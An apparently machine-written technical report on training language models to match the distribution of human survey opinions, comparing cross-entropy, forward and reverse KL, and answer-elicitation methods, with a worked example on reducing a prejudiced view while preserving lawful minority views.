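# Choosing a Divergence and Penalising Harmful Views When Language Models Are Trained to Match Human Opinion

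## What does it mean to match a distribution of opinions, and why are harmful views a problem?

A large language model is a computer program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Distributional alignment means training such a model so that its answers to opinion questions occur in the same proportions as in some human population. Developers measure the remaining mismatch with a loss, a number that training reduces. Losses differ in which errors they penalise most, and the choice of loss matters especially for opinions that few people hold. Some of these opinions are lawful minority views and others are prejudice. A developer may want a model to keep voicing unpopular policy positions but voice prejudice less often than people do.

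Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asked a panel of Americans what priority the federal government should give to spending more on education for the sake of future generations. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) reports that 53.8% said it should be a top priority, 34.0% an important but not a top priority, and 8.2% a lower priority, while 3.9% said it should not be done. These four shares are the target distribution, p. The model distribution, q, consists of the probabilities that a model gives each of the same four answers. If the two match, a model asked the question a thousand times will answer "a top priority" about 538 times and "should not be done" about 39 times.

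This goal is unusual because most machine-learning tests have one correct answer per question, and a model does best by always giving it. Here, a model that always picks the most popular option misrepresents the 46% of people who chose something else.

In *Position*, a paper that proposes a roadmap for AI systems that reflect diverse values, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call the goal distributional pluralism. A model meets it if it is as likely to give any particular response to a prompt as the reference population is. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) puts this simply as expressing a view 70% of the time if 70% of people hold it. Under Overton pluralism, the model instead gives all the reasonable answers, however many people hold each one. Under steerable pluralism, it answers faithfully from one specified perspective.

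Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, apply all three to an invented question, whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton answer covers expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions and making no change. A steered answer might consistently prioritise access for people with limited mobility. A distributional model has to reproduce the split among residents, which in their example is 50, 30 and 20%.

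### From scores to a loss

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For every token that could come next it computes a raw score, the logit. When a survey question has lettered options, only the logits of the letters matter, and a formula named softmax turns them into probabilities:

q(i) = exp(z(i)) / sum over all options j of exp(z(j))

where z(i) is the logit of option i. Suppose the four options of the education question have logits 2, 1, 0 and −1. Softmax gives 64.4%, 23.7%, 8.7% and 3.2%, which is in the neighbourhood of the Pew shares but too heavy on the first option.

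The usual score for the mismatch is cross-entropy, −Σ p(i) log q(i), which is about 1.06 for the logits above (using natural logarithms). Cross-entropy is a proper loss, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the model distribution equals the target. Here the minimum is 1.03, reached when q equals the Pew shares. It is above zero because people disagree, so no forecast can predict each respondent's answer with certainty. A model that puts 97% on "a top priority" and 1% on each of the other answers scores 2.14, even though "a top priority" is the public's most common answer.

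Training adjusts the logits in the direction that lowers the loss. For cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to logit i is q(i) − p(i). The slope is positive when the model gives an answer more often than people do (overproduction), so training lowers the logit. Training raises the logit when the model gives the answer too rarely (underproduction). The updates stop when the two distributions agree, at least on the questions in the training set.

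Supervised fine-tuning applies this procedure to an existing model, using examples of the answers it should give. A developer can supply the survey shares directly or respondents' answers one at a time. Both give the model the same target, because if 538 of every 1,000 training examples answer "a top priority", cross-entropy pulls the model towards 53.8%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that supervised fine-tuning amounts to minimising forward KL, one of the divergences that can serve as a loss.

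In reinforcement learning, the model generates an answer without a target answer to copy, a rule or second model gives it a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the reward comes from a model fitted to people's ratings. An ordinary reward does not preserve proportions. If option i earns reward r(i), the expected reward is the sum of q(i) r(i), which is largest when all the probability is on the option with the highest reward. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the original model, which reduces this effect but does not make matching the survey shares the goal. *MaD-RL* (2026) instead derives the reward from the mismatch between the two distributions.

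### Two survey data sets

Most of the research draws its target distributions from two collections of public polls. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA from 15 polls of Pew's American Trends Panel. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects from guns to personal relationships, with the share of respondents who chose each answer, both overall and in 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats or people over 65. Survey weights can correct these shares for the kinds of people a poll over- or under-samples. To measure a model's opinion, Santurkar and colleagues take the probabilities of the answer letters, leave out refusals and rescale the rest to sum to one.

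OpinionQA covers only the United States. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, assembled GlobalOpinionQA to compare countries. It has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, with answer shares by country. Opinion in these data is often split. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) reports that in 56.8% of question-and-country pairs, no answer gets more than 60%.

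The models in these early studies were far more one-sided than the people surveyed. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was tuned on human feedback, typically put over 99% of its probability on one option. Durmus and colleagues asked an Anthropic model whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, and it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. The share of respondents who chose that answer was 41.2% in the United States, 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia.

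Sorensen and colleagues then compared several models before and after alignment training, the fine-tuning that makes a raw model helpful and inoffensive. On the American answers in GlobalOpinionQA, the Jensen-Shannon distance, where 0 is a perfect match, rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. The models are old and the comparison is small, but the results are a reason to train for the distribution explicitly instead of expecting ordinary alignment to preserve it.

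### When the population is prejudiced

Both collections contain questions on which some respondents give prejudiced answers. One GlobalOpinionQA item asks whether men on the whole make better business executives than women. Another asks whether employers should favour a country's own people over immigrants when jobs are scarce, although agreeing with that is much less clearly prejudice and may be an ordinary position on labour policy. A model trained to match the share of respondents who gave each answer will reproduce all of these views.

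Sorensen and colleagues list harmful responses among the limitations of distributional pluralism. Its "proportional nature" means that a model gives more common opinions more often, "even if this response is harmful". They suggest that "a window of reasonableness", borrowed from Overton pluralism, might mitigate the problem. They define a reasonable answer as one with suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or one with which "significant swaths of the population would agree". Designers may add further restrictions, for instance on grounds of safety. To find the window, they suggest surveying people, grouping the answers, and then polling for reasonableness, requiring a minimum level of support, or filtering by some other top-down rule.

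Popularity is a weak test for screening out harmful views. A prejudice that a quarter of the country shares easily passes a support threshold, while an eccentric but harmless opinion may fail it. The hard cases therefore depend on the restrictions from above, and somebody has to decide what those cover.

How much harm is tolerable depends on who receives the output and why. Sorensen and colleagues see distributional pluralism as crucial wherever a model stands in for a population, as when researchers pilot a questionnaire before paying for human respondents or simulate a society of interacting agents. Such researchers may want to know how widespread a prejudice is, and a model that omits it gives them a wrong answer. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025) describes RLHF-trained models as producing overly sanitised survey answers that under-represent real social biases, and *Mitigating Social Desirability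 Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) warns that alignment training may suppress implicit biases that a realistic simulation needs.

Whether simulated respondents are reliable enough to use is a separate dispute. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that in early studies, models given demographic descriptions reproduced aggregate patterns in American political surveys, but later work found that they misrepresent variation within the population. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), studies consistently find that simulated samples vary too little and that groups are flattened or caricatured. In a September 2026 piece cited by *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), Pew answered "not really" to the question of whether AI can stand in for survey-takers.

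Users of a general assistant mostly see one answer, not the share of people who hold each opinion, and they may take that answer as advice. Sorensen and colleagues point out that it is not obvious which population such a model should match, and that random variation between answers is unwelcome where behaviour needs tight control, as in customer support. Santurkar and colleagues caution that a model that agrees perfectly with the public may also replicate human biases. They cite racist views as a case where closer agreement is undesirable, and they offer their data set as a way to probe models, not as a benchmark to optimise indiscriminately.

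Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) argue in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* that structural inequality shapes the distribution of opinion, so copying it naively can carry existing exclusions forward. In their view, a system need not represent harmful or oppressive perspectives as equals and can instead treat them as risks or objections to address. Wu and Bodhwani separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs, and ask evaluators to state whether a model estimates the human distribution or deliberately changes it. This request seems right, because a model whose developer has reduced its prejudice may be a better assistant, but its answers to the affected questions no longer estimate public opinion.

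### Two small shares

We can work through this conflict numerically using an invented survey question about how the state should treat a religious minority. Its four options run from most to least favourable to the group.

| Option | Answer | Target share p |
|---|---|---|
| A | Equal rights, and more money for programmes that help the group | 0.50 |
| B | Equal rights, and the programmes stay as they are | 0.27 |
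| C | Equal rights, but the programmes should end | 0.15 |
| D | The group should not have equal rights | 0.08 |

Option C is a legitimate minority view. Few people hold it, but it is a lawful position on public spending, and the designer has no reason to suppress it. Option D denies a group equal rights. It is a "harmful view", which here means only that the designer has decided the model should voice it less often than the population does.

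The two options can go wrong in different ways. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor et al., 2022) distinguishes instance harm, which a single output causes by itself, from distributional harm, which appears only across many outputs. A slur is an instance harm. The sentence "he was a doctor" harms nobody by itself, but a model may cause distributional harm if it makes doctors male more often than any other gender when the context doesn't specify one. Detecting that harm requires counting across many outputs.

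Under this distinction, voicing D is an instance harm. A perfectly matched assistant that answers the question a million times will say about 80,000 times that the minority should not have equal rights. Losing C is a distributional harm. If the model gives C 1% of the time instead of 15%, no single answer is objectionable, and a user who gets A or B cannot tell that a lawful opinion has nearly vanished. Rauh and colleagues observe that it can make sense to aim for an overall reduction in an instance harm, while distributional harm is often measured by comparing groups. The designer therefore wants the model to give D less often and to give C as often as the survey respondents did.

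A loss computed only from p and q cannot serve both aims. For example, a model with q = (0.56, 0.33, 0.09, 0.02) underproduces C and D by six percentage points each. The slope of the cross-entropy is −0.06 for both logits, so one training step raises the logit for denying equal rights by the same amount as the logit for ending the programmes. Other losses weigh shares of 0.15 and 0.08 differently, and some also depend on an option's position in the order, but neither size nor position shows which view is lawful.

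Requiring a minimum level of support has the same defect. A 10% threshold would remove D, the prejudiced view, and keep C, the lawful one, but only because D is rarer in this population. If their shares were swapped, the same threshold would remove C and keep D. Survey shares can't identify which view is harmful, so someone has to label D as harmful separately.

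## Which answers are being matched: token probabilities, sampled answers or stated percentages?

The model distribution q in the previous section came from the probabilities of the option letters. A developer can also ask the model the same question many times and count the answers, or ask it what percentage of people would choose each option. The three methods often give different results for the same model, so a loss that matches one of them to a survey may leave the other two far from the survey results.

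### Letter probabilities

Computing letter probabilities takes a single pass through the model. The developer applies softmax to the logits of the option letters at the point where the answer would begin. The result changes smoothly with the model's weights, so its gradient can be computed directly, which makes letter probabilities the easiest of the three to train on. This method requires access to the logits. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) notes that most companies selling access to models reveal only the probabilities of the highest-ranked tokens, so an option with low probability may be missing.

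Letter probabilities also depend on the order of the options. Suppose a model reproduces the shares for the invented question about a religious minority (50, 27, 15 and 8%), except that it adds 1 to the logit of whichever option comes first. It gives the denial of equal rights (D) a probability of 4.3% if equal rights with more money (A) comes first, and 19.1% if D comes first. Averaging over several orders reduces the problem but requires one pass per order.

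### Counted answers

The developer asks the model the same question perhaps 100 times and tallies how often its written answers choose each option. If the model always replies with a single letter, and the software samples that letter in proportion to its probability, each option's share of the answers approaches its letter's probability as the number of repetitions grows.

Deployed models often don't meet these conditions. Developers can divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax, and a temperature below 1 makes the most likely answers even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, a model whose letter probabilities match our four shares exactly would answer A 71.1% of the time, B 20.7%, C 6.4% and D 1.8%. Option C, the lawful view that the programmes should end, would lose more than half its share.

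Models may also reason in writing before they answer. *Beyond Averages* (2026) compared sampled answers with human choices in a 2010 experiment on buying instant noodles in Korea. Prompting for explicit reasoning made the match worse across model families and sizes. The experiment was about purchases rather than opinions, but the result is a reason not to assume that reasoning makes simulated respondents more realistic.

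Gradients can't pass directly through a count of sampled answers. If an update raises the probability of answer D from 8.0% to 8.1%, the same 100 random draws will usually produce the same count. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by rewarding the sampled answers, but it needs many samples, and small counts are subject to random error.

Option order and wording affect counts too. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o descriptions of 100 people and had it answer 100 OpinionQA questions once as each person. They measured the mismatch by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to agree. The distance was 0.46 with a fixed prompt and 0.36 when they varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and where the personal description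 appeared. On a subset of 13 questions, varying the order alone lowered the distance from 0.481 to 0.416, and varying the phrasing alone lowered it to 0.422. Varying only spaces, punctuation and a prefix made little difference.

### Stated percentages

The third option is to ask the model for the whole distribution, for example "A: 50%, B: 27%, C: 15%, D: 8%". Researchers call this a verbalized distribution. It needs no access to logits and takes one call, far fewer than sampling needs when there are many possible answers. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* tested Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on destinations for flights from Indianapolis. One request for a distribution yielded 35 destinations, while 300 requests for a single destination yielded two.

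Stated percentages are text, so a developer can fine-tune a model to write the right ones, with the gradient passing through the probabilities of the digits. However, ordinary cross-entropy on tokens ignores numerical closeness. If the correct text is "8%", it penalises probability on "9" as much as probability on "2". This training also teaches the model to estimate public opinion better, which may not change the answers it gives when a user asks for its own view.

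### How far the three disagree

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, ran the first careful comparison. They used 100 questions from OpinionQA, 100 from GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read books from a set of 235. They asked five models to represent groups such as Democrats or women, sometimes only naming the group and sometimes also showing its answers to five similar questions. For the sampled version, each model wrote 30 answers in one reply.

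| Model | Stated percentages | String of 30 answers | Letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not reported |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not reported |

These are average total variation distances, so lower is better. Giving every option the same probability scores 0.363, which is better than the letter probabilities of all three models that have them. The main problem with the letter probabilities was that they were too concentrated on one or two options. When Meister and colleagues adjusted the temperature to flatten them, the distance fell to 0.273 for GPT-4 and 0.296 for GPT-3.5, but only to 0.469 for Llama.

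Their string of 30 answers is probably closer to a stated distribution than to repeated questioning. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o what distribution to follow and asked for lists of 20 answers, separate calls produced the answers in nearly the same order, which would not happen with independent random draws. When they asked for one answer at a time with a target of 70% A and 30% B, the model answered A in all 200 calls, though it could still describe the 70/30 split correctly.

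Later work has mostly confirmed the advantage of stated percentages. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human behaviour, found them more accurate than token probabilities for every instruction-tuned model it tested. On OpinionQA, Jang and colleagues got a distance of 0.22 by asking once for percentages, compared with 0.46 by counting answers. Choosing simulated people to resemble each question's actual respondents did not help. In a separate test with 50 repeated calls, the model gave the same answer every time for 57% of person-question pairs.

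They also tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only on artificial targets such as a fair coin. Sampling one answer at a time missed the target by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 tests, while lists of 20 answers never missed by more than 0.05. The newer models therefore still sample badly one answer at a time, but these tests did not measure how well they estimate public opinion.

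Stated percentages tend to be too flat, meaning too close to an even split. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) measured this in *Speak vs. Know* using normalised entropy, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when every option has an equal share. Across six models and three data sets, the average was 0.32 for letter probabilities, 0.75 for people and 0.85 for stated percentages. This flatness inflates small shares. If a model's estimate for our invented question lay a fifth of the way from the true shares to an even split, the model would report that 11.4% of people want to deny the minority equal rights, when the true figure is 8%.

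A flat estimate can also make a model look better informed than it is. Liu and colleagues found that OLMo-3.1-32B's stated percentages matched opinion in Mongolia second best among 66 countries and regions, although its training data contained almost no Mongolian text. They attribute this to Mongolian opinion being almost evenly split in the survey. The ranking of models also depends on which type of answer is used. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), which covers nine tasks, the ranking by stated distributions correlated at only 0.51 with the ranking by sampled answers.

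### Why the probabilities pile up

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the concentration to the people whose ratings train the models. Their hypothesis is that raters prefer familiar text, so the reward for a response y has two parts:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the response's real quality, π_ref(y) is the probability that the model gave it before alignment training, and α is the strength of the preference for familiar text. RLHF with a penalty of strength β for straying from the original model then has this optimum:

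π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally good, only the power γ matters. It exceeds 1 whenever raters prefer familiar text, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones. Setting γ = 2 changes our four shares just as a temperature of 0.5 does, and C again falls from 15% to 6.4%. To test whether raters prefer familiar text, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had scored as equally correct, and estimated α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the model that supplied π_ref.

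Preference ratings can't be the whole cause of this concentration. In Zhang and colleagues' test on poems, the diversity of a model's output fell from 45.4% to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, then to 10.8% after preference training. Jang and colleagues also found that instruction tuning worsened the sampling of Mistral-7B, whose published description mentions no RLHF. A developer who drops RLHF should therefore still expect some concentration.

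### Answers outside the list

Most conversations don't limit a model to a fixed set of answers the way multiple-choice questions do. Jo trained a small Llama model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people for short answers in their own words. When the show asked for something people read besides books, 49 answered magazines, 43 newspapers, 4 road signs and 2 billboards.

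These answers can span several tokens, so Jo arranged them in a tree. If 30 of 100 respondents answer "umbrella" and 10 answer "umpire", and both words begin with the token "um", the target probability for "um" is 40%. After "um", the target is 75% for "brella" and 25% for "pire". Jo applied cross-entropy at every branch, with extra weight on the first token because it determines which branches can follow. The gradient passes through the whole tree.

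To measure the result, Jo first multiplied the probabilities of the tokens in each listed answer. The model can write anything, so the probabilities of the listed answers need not sum to one, and before training they summed to nearly zero. The total variation formula then gives about 0.5, because it counts the probability missing from the listed answers but not the probability that went to other text. Counting all other text as one more answer would give nearly 1. Training lowered the average distance to 0.45 and raised the sum, but the sum was still well below one.

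In a second test, Jo generated 100 answers per question, grouped those with similar meanings, added up the probabilities in each group and rescaled the groups to sum to one. The average distance was 0.67 on new questions, 7 percentage points better than before training. The share of questions on which no answer matched the human list fell from about 30% to 20%. The 0.67 doesn't show that the second test went worse than the first, because the first test's 0.45 leaves out the unlisted text. Grouping also adds error, since the similarity threshold determines whether two phrasings count as one opinion. The training had side effects, including jokes that stopped before the punchline.

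The same difficulty arises when a model refuses to answer a survey question. Suppose it refuses our question half the time and otherwise answers in exactly the right proportions. If we rescale the probabilities of the four letters to sum to one, the distance is 0, a perfect match. Without rescaling, the distance is 0.25, and if we count refusal as a fifth answer, it is 0.5. Only the last figure reflects what users receive, which is a refusal half the time and D in 4% of conversations instead of 8%.

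In "Verbalized Sampling", Zhang and colleagues extend stated percentages to free text by asking a model for, say, five responses with a probability for each. On 40 questions such as "Name a US state", this technique covered more of the correct answers than asking for one answer at a time. How often each answer appeared was also closer to its frequency in a large collection of web text, although that is not a survey of people. A more relevant test simulated people being persuaded to donate to charity, and the technique brought the distribution of donations closer to the human one.

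The stated probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with simply asking for all the answers, using simple questions and up to 1,000 answers each. With GPT-4o, coverage was 92.2% for verbalized sampling and 94.1% for the plain request. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, coverage was slightly higher for verbalized sampling.

### Reporting a view and voicing it

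An assistant can match the same survey by stating "8% of people think this group should not have equal rights" or by answering "this group should not have equal rights" in 8% of conversations. The first tells the user a fact about public opinion. The second expresses the prejudice itself, and only it does the harm that led the designer to label D harmful.

Controlling a model's letter probabilities does not necessarily control its stated percentages, or vice versa. Liu and colleagues asked three models to represent national groups on World Values Survey questions, and the option with the highest stated percentage differed from the option with the highest letter probability on 37% of questions. They then averaged the two distributions, with weights chosen to keep the model's most likely answer ranked first. The average summarises the model better, but they calculate it outside the model, so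 users still receive the same answers. They did not retrain the models, so their results do not show how far a limit trained into the letter probabilities would carry over to stated percentages.

If a developer trains the probability of the letter D down to 1%, the model may still deny the minority equal rights in open conversation, where it answers in its own words instead of choosing a letter. It may also answer D more than 1% of the time if the software asks it for percentages and then draws an answer from them, as one version of the donation simulation did. Training the stated percentage down to 1% would be worse, because the model would misinform anyone who asked how common the prejudice is and might still voice it as often as before.

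The separation also lets researchers piloting a questionnaire ask an assistant what percentage of people would give prejudiced answers, even if it rarely gives them itself. They should treat the result as an estimate, since in Meister and colleagues' comparison the best model was only somewhat better than people guessing what others think (0.204 against 0.250, where lower is better). A developer who wants to restrain an assistant should check the answers it generates at the temperature users get, and check separately that it still reports D's 8% when someone asks what people believe.

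## Does forward KL keep harmful views and reverse KL drop minority ones?

The most familiar losses for matching survey shares are the two directions of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Papers on language models often call forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak in a distribution, such as a popular opinion. This contrast applies only when something stops the model from matching the survey exactly. In that case, a model trained with forward KL is expected to keep every view that people hold, including prejudice, and one trained with reverse KL is expected to drop rare views, including lawful dissent, but neither direction separates dissent from prejudice.

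### What each direction measures

Forward KL is an average over the answers people give, and reverse KL is an average over the answers the model gives:

KL(p||q) = Σ p(i) log(p(i)/q(i))  (forward)

KL(q||p) = Σ q(i) log(q(i)/p(i))  (reverse)

Forward KL equals cross-entropy minus a constant that depends only on the survey, so the cross-entropy training described earlier also minimises forward KL. Names vary between papers, so it is safer to check the formula. For instance, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* uses "forward" for a divergence whose first argument is the trained model, which this report calls reverse KL.

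The table below shows the terms for our invented question about a religious minority, using the earlier example of a model that underproduces C and D by six percentage points each.

| Option | Survey p | Model q | Forward term | Reverse term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: equal rights, more money | 0.50 | 0.56 | −0.057 | 0.063 |
| B: equal rights, programmes stay | 0.27 | 0.33 | −0.054 | 0.066 |
| C: equal rights, programmes end | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.077 | −0.046 |
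| D: no equal rights | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.111 | −0.028 |
| Total (before rounding the terms) | | | 0.077 | 0.056 |

The positive terms in the forward column come from the two answers the model gives too rarely, and those in the reverse column come from the two it gives too often.

The difference is largest when a probability reaches zero. Suppose the model never gives D and spreads D's 8% over the other options in proportion to their shares. Forward KL is then infinite, while reverse KL is −log(0.92), or 0.083. If the model instead drops C, the lawful view that the programmes should end, in the same way, reverse KL is 0.163.

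Now suppose the model matches the survey except that 5% of its answers are a slur that no respondent used. This time reverse KL is infinite and forward KL is only 0.051. Reverse KL therefore strongly discourages harmful answers that are absent from the survey, but not D, because 8% of respondents chose it.

### The same minimum

Both divergences are zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. *SelecTKD* (2025), a paper on training small models to imitate large ones, proves that reverse KL, like forward KL, has its only minimum at the target distribution, which here is the survey shares. A model with a separate logit for each option can reach this minimum by setting each logit to the logarithm of the option's share. It then answers C 15% of the time and D 8% of the time, whichever divergence the developer chose.

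GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, illustrate this by fitting two kinds of model to a target with more than one peak. The first was a bell curve, which has only a centre and a width to adjust. It covered one peak when fitted with reverse KL and spread out to cover them all when fitted with forward KL. The second model had a separate logit for each outcome, and it reproduced the target well with either direction of KL.

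The two losses are also nearly equal close to the target, where both are approximately

½ Σ (q(i) − p(i))² / p(i)

If a model gives A and B each one percentage point too often and C and D each one point too rarely, forward KL is 0.00131 and reverse KL is 0.00128. Dividing by p(i) makes a one-point error on D count about six times as much as one on A, but the error on D counts the same whether the model gives D too often or too rarely.

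Forward and reverse KL lead to different models when the model is too limited to fit the target, when several questions share the same parameters, when the survey shares are noisy, or when training stops early. They also lead to different models when another term in the loss conflicts with the divergence, such as a penalty on harmful answers.

### When the model can't fit every view

Suppose people answer an open-ended question about religious minorities, and their answers form three clusters with no overlap. Of these people, 85% support equal rights with public funding, 10% support equal rights but want the state to stop funding any religion, and 5% would deny the minorities equal rights. Suppose also that the model can imitate only one cluster.

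Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CoDMD*, a paper on video generation, derive which cluster reverse KL favours. If the model imitates cluster j perfectly, each of its answers is more probable under the model than in the population by a factor of 1/π(j), where π(j) is the cluster's share. The average of log(q/p) is therefore

KL(q||p) = −log π(j)

If a model puts all its probability on one of three clusters with shares of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, the reverse KL is 0.16, 2.30 or 3.00 respectively. Minimising it among these options keeps the largest cluster and drops both the lawful dissent and the prejudice. If 85% of people were prejudiced, it would keep only the prejudiced cluster.

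When the model imitates a cluster imperfectly, the loss also includes the KL divergence from the model to that cluster. Imitating a smaller cluster can therefore give a lower loss if that cluster is much easier to imitate. For the 10% cluster to give a lower loss than the 85% cluster, the divergence would have to be more than 2.14 higher for the larger cluster. The loss has no separate penalty for leaving out the other clusters.

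Forward KL becomes infinite if the model gives any cluster of opinion zero probability, so a limited model has to spread its probability. This can lead it to produce opinions that hardly anyone holds. For example, suppose 45% of people choose each extreme of a five-point scale, 4% choose each of the answers next to the extremes, and 2% choose the middle. Suppose also that the model picks a point on the scale by counting the heads in four coin tosses, and that training can adjust only the coin's bias. The model's distribution then always has either a single peak or two equal peaks next to each other.

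| Answer | Strongly against | Against | Neutral | For | Strongly for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 45% | 4% | 2% | 4% | 45% |
| Best fit, forward KL | 6% | 25% | 38% | 25% | 6% |
| Best fit, reverse KL | 90% | 10% | 0.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Forward KL leads to a fair coin, which makes "neutral" the most common answer. Reverse KL leads to a coin that almost always lands the same way. The mirror image of the last row fits equally well, so which half of the population the model drops depends on where training starts. Neither fit represents a divided public accurately, although the forward fit preserves the average opinion.

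It is less clear how often real language models are this limited. Most of the evidence comes from distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities of a larger "teacher". *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) argues that students rarely have enough capacity, or are trained precisely enough, for forward and reverse KL to give the same result, especially with large vocabularies. A survey question with four answer options is much easier to match, so this argument applies more to free text than to multiple choice.

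*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compared the two directions using a teacher with 1.82 billion parameters and a student with 546 million. The student's cross-entropy on real text (lower is better) was 2.42 after training with forward KL and 2.70 after reverse KL. The direction can therefore matter, but this test favours forward KL because forward KL is itself cross-entropy minus a constant.

Reverse KL doesn't always narrow a distribution, either. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) shows mathematically that as the teacher's probabilities approach an even split, reverse KL becomes equivalent to forward KL, and both make a limited student's answers more varied than the teacher's. In the paper's experiments with language models, reverse KL did not produce this extra variety on average. The mathematical result still suggests that describing reverse KL as mode-seeking is least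 reliable for questions on which opinion is evenly split.

### Shared parameters and noisy surveys

A large model may be able to fit the answers to any one question but not to several at once. Suppose that 30% of people in one country and 1% in another hold a view, and that the model gives the same answers whichever country is named. Minimising the average forward KL gives the ordinary average of the two distributions, so the model expresses the view 15.5% of the time. Minimising the average reverse KL gives their geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two shares), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The model then expresses the view only 6.2% of the time.

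If nobody in the second country held the view, the result would be 15% under forward KL and zero under reverse KL. Under reverse KL, a single population without the view can therefore remove it from the shared answer. This is useful if the view is a prejudice confined to one country, but damaging if it is a national minority's legitimate demand.

Sampling noise has a similar effect. If 8% of a population would choose D, there is a 19% chance that nobody in a random sample of 20 will. Reverse KL is then infinite unless the model gives D zero probability. Forward KL stays finite because it has no term for an answer with zero share. If the model has to fit one distribution to many such samples, minimising forward KL gives D its average share across them, which tends towards the true 8%, while minimising reverse KL gives D zero probability if any sample contains no D. Adding a small number to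 every count avoids the zero, but reverse KL will still tend to understate rare answers.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, find no general tendency for forward KL to make models too varied in practice. They measure variety by the probability that two independent answers to the same question match, which is 35% for the survey shares in our example. Fine-tuning with cross-entropy on limited data could leave this probability too high or too low, depending on the model and the data. Before fine-tuning, the probability was higher for three of their four models than for people in three large surveys, typically by a factor of 1.6 to 2.9. With enough survey answers to train on, the typical ratio of the model's probability to the human one came close to 1 for all four.

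They also prove that the gap in this probability between the model and the population can't exceed the square root of forward KL. Low forward KL therefore rules out a severe loss of variety, but a model can match people's variety and still get the share of each view wrong. If it gave C 8% of the time and D 15% of the time, its answers would coincide as often as people's do, even though it had nearly doubled the prejudice and nearly halved the lawful dissent.

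### What happens when training stops early

Even a model that could match the survey perfectly may not get there. Developers often stop training early to prevent overfitting, which is when a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. The slopes of the two losses then determine which views have recovered by the time training stops. Forward KL has the slope already given for cross-entropy, q(i) − p(i). For reverse KL, the slope for the logit of option i is:

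q(i) × [log(q(i)/p(i)) − KL(q||p)]

A negative slope again means that training raises the logit. Unlike the forward formula, the reverse formula is multiplied by q(i), so an option's reverse slope approaches zero as its probability does, however far that probability is below the survey's.

The next table shows what happens when either C or D has become very rare. In each case the other three options keep their survey proportions.

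| Probability of the rare option | C, forward | C, reverse | D, forward | D, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.140 | −0.028 | −0.070 | −0.021 |
| 0.1% | −0.149 | −0.0052 | −0.079 | −0.0045 |
| 0.01% | −0.150 | −0.0007 | −0.080 | −0.0007 |

At 0.01%, the forward slope is about 200 times as large as the reverse slope for C and about 120 times as large for D. Forward KL restores a view that has almost vanished, whether it is lawful dissent or prejudice, while reverse KL barely restores either.

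This matters for opinion training because many assistants start out one-sided. Santurkar and colleagues' example, a model that put over 99% of its probability on one option, is close to the bottom rows of this table. If a developer fine-tunes such a model only briefly with reverse KL, minority views may remain missing, even though longer training would restore them.

The slope of forward KL with respect to a probability contains the ratio p/q, which grows without limit as q approaches zero. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that this can make training unstable. But for an option's logit, softmax multiplies the ratio by q, which cancels the denominator and keeps the slope between −1 and 1. The instability should therefore not arise at the logits when a developer trains on the answer letters of a survey question.

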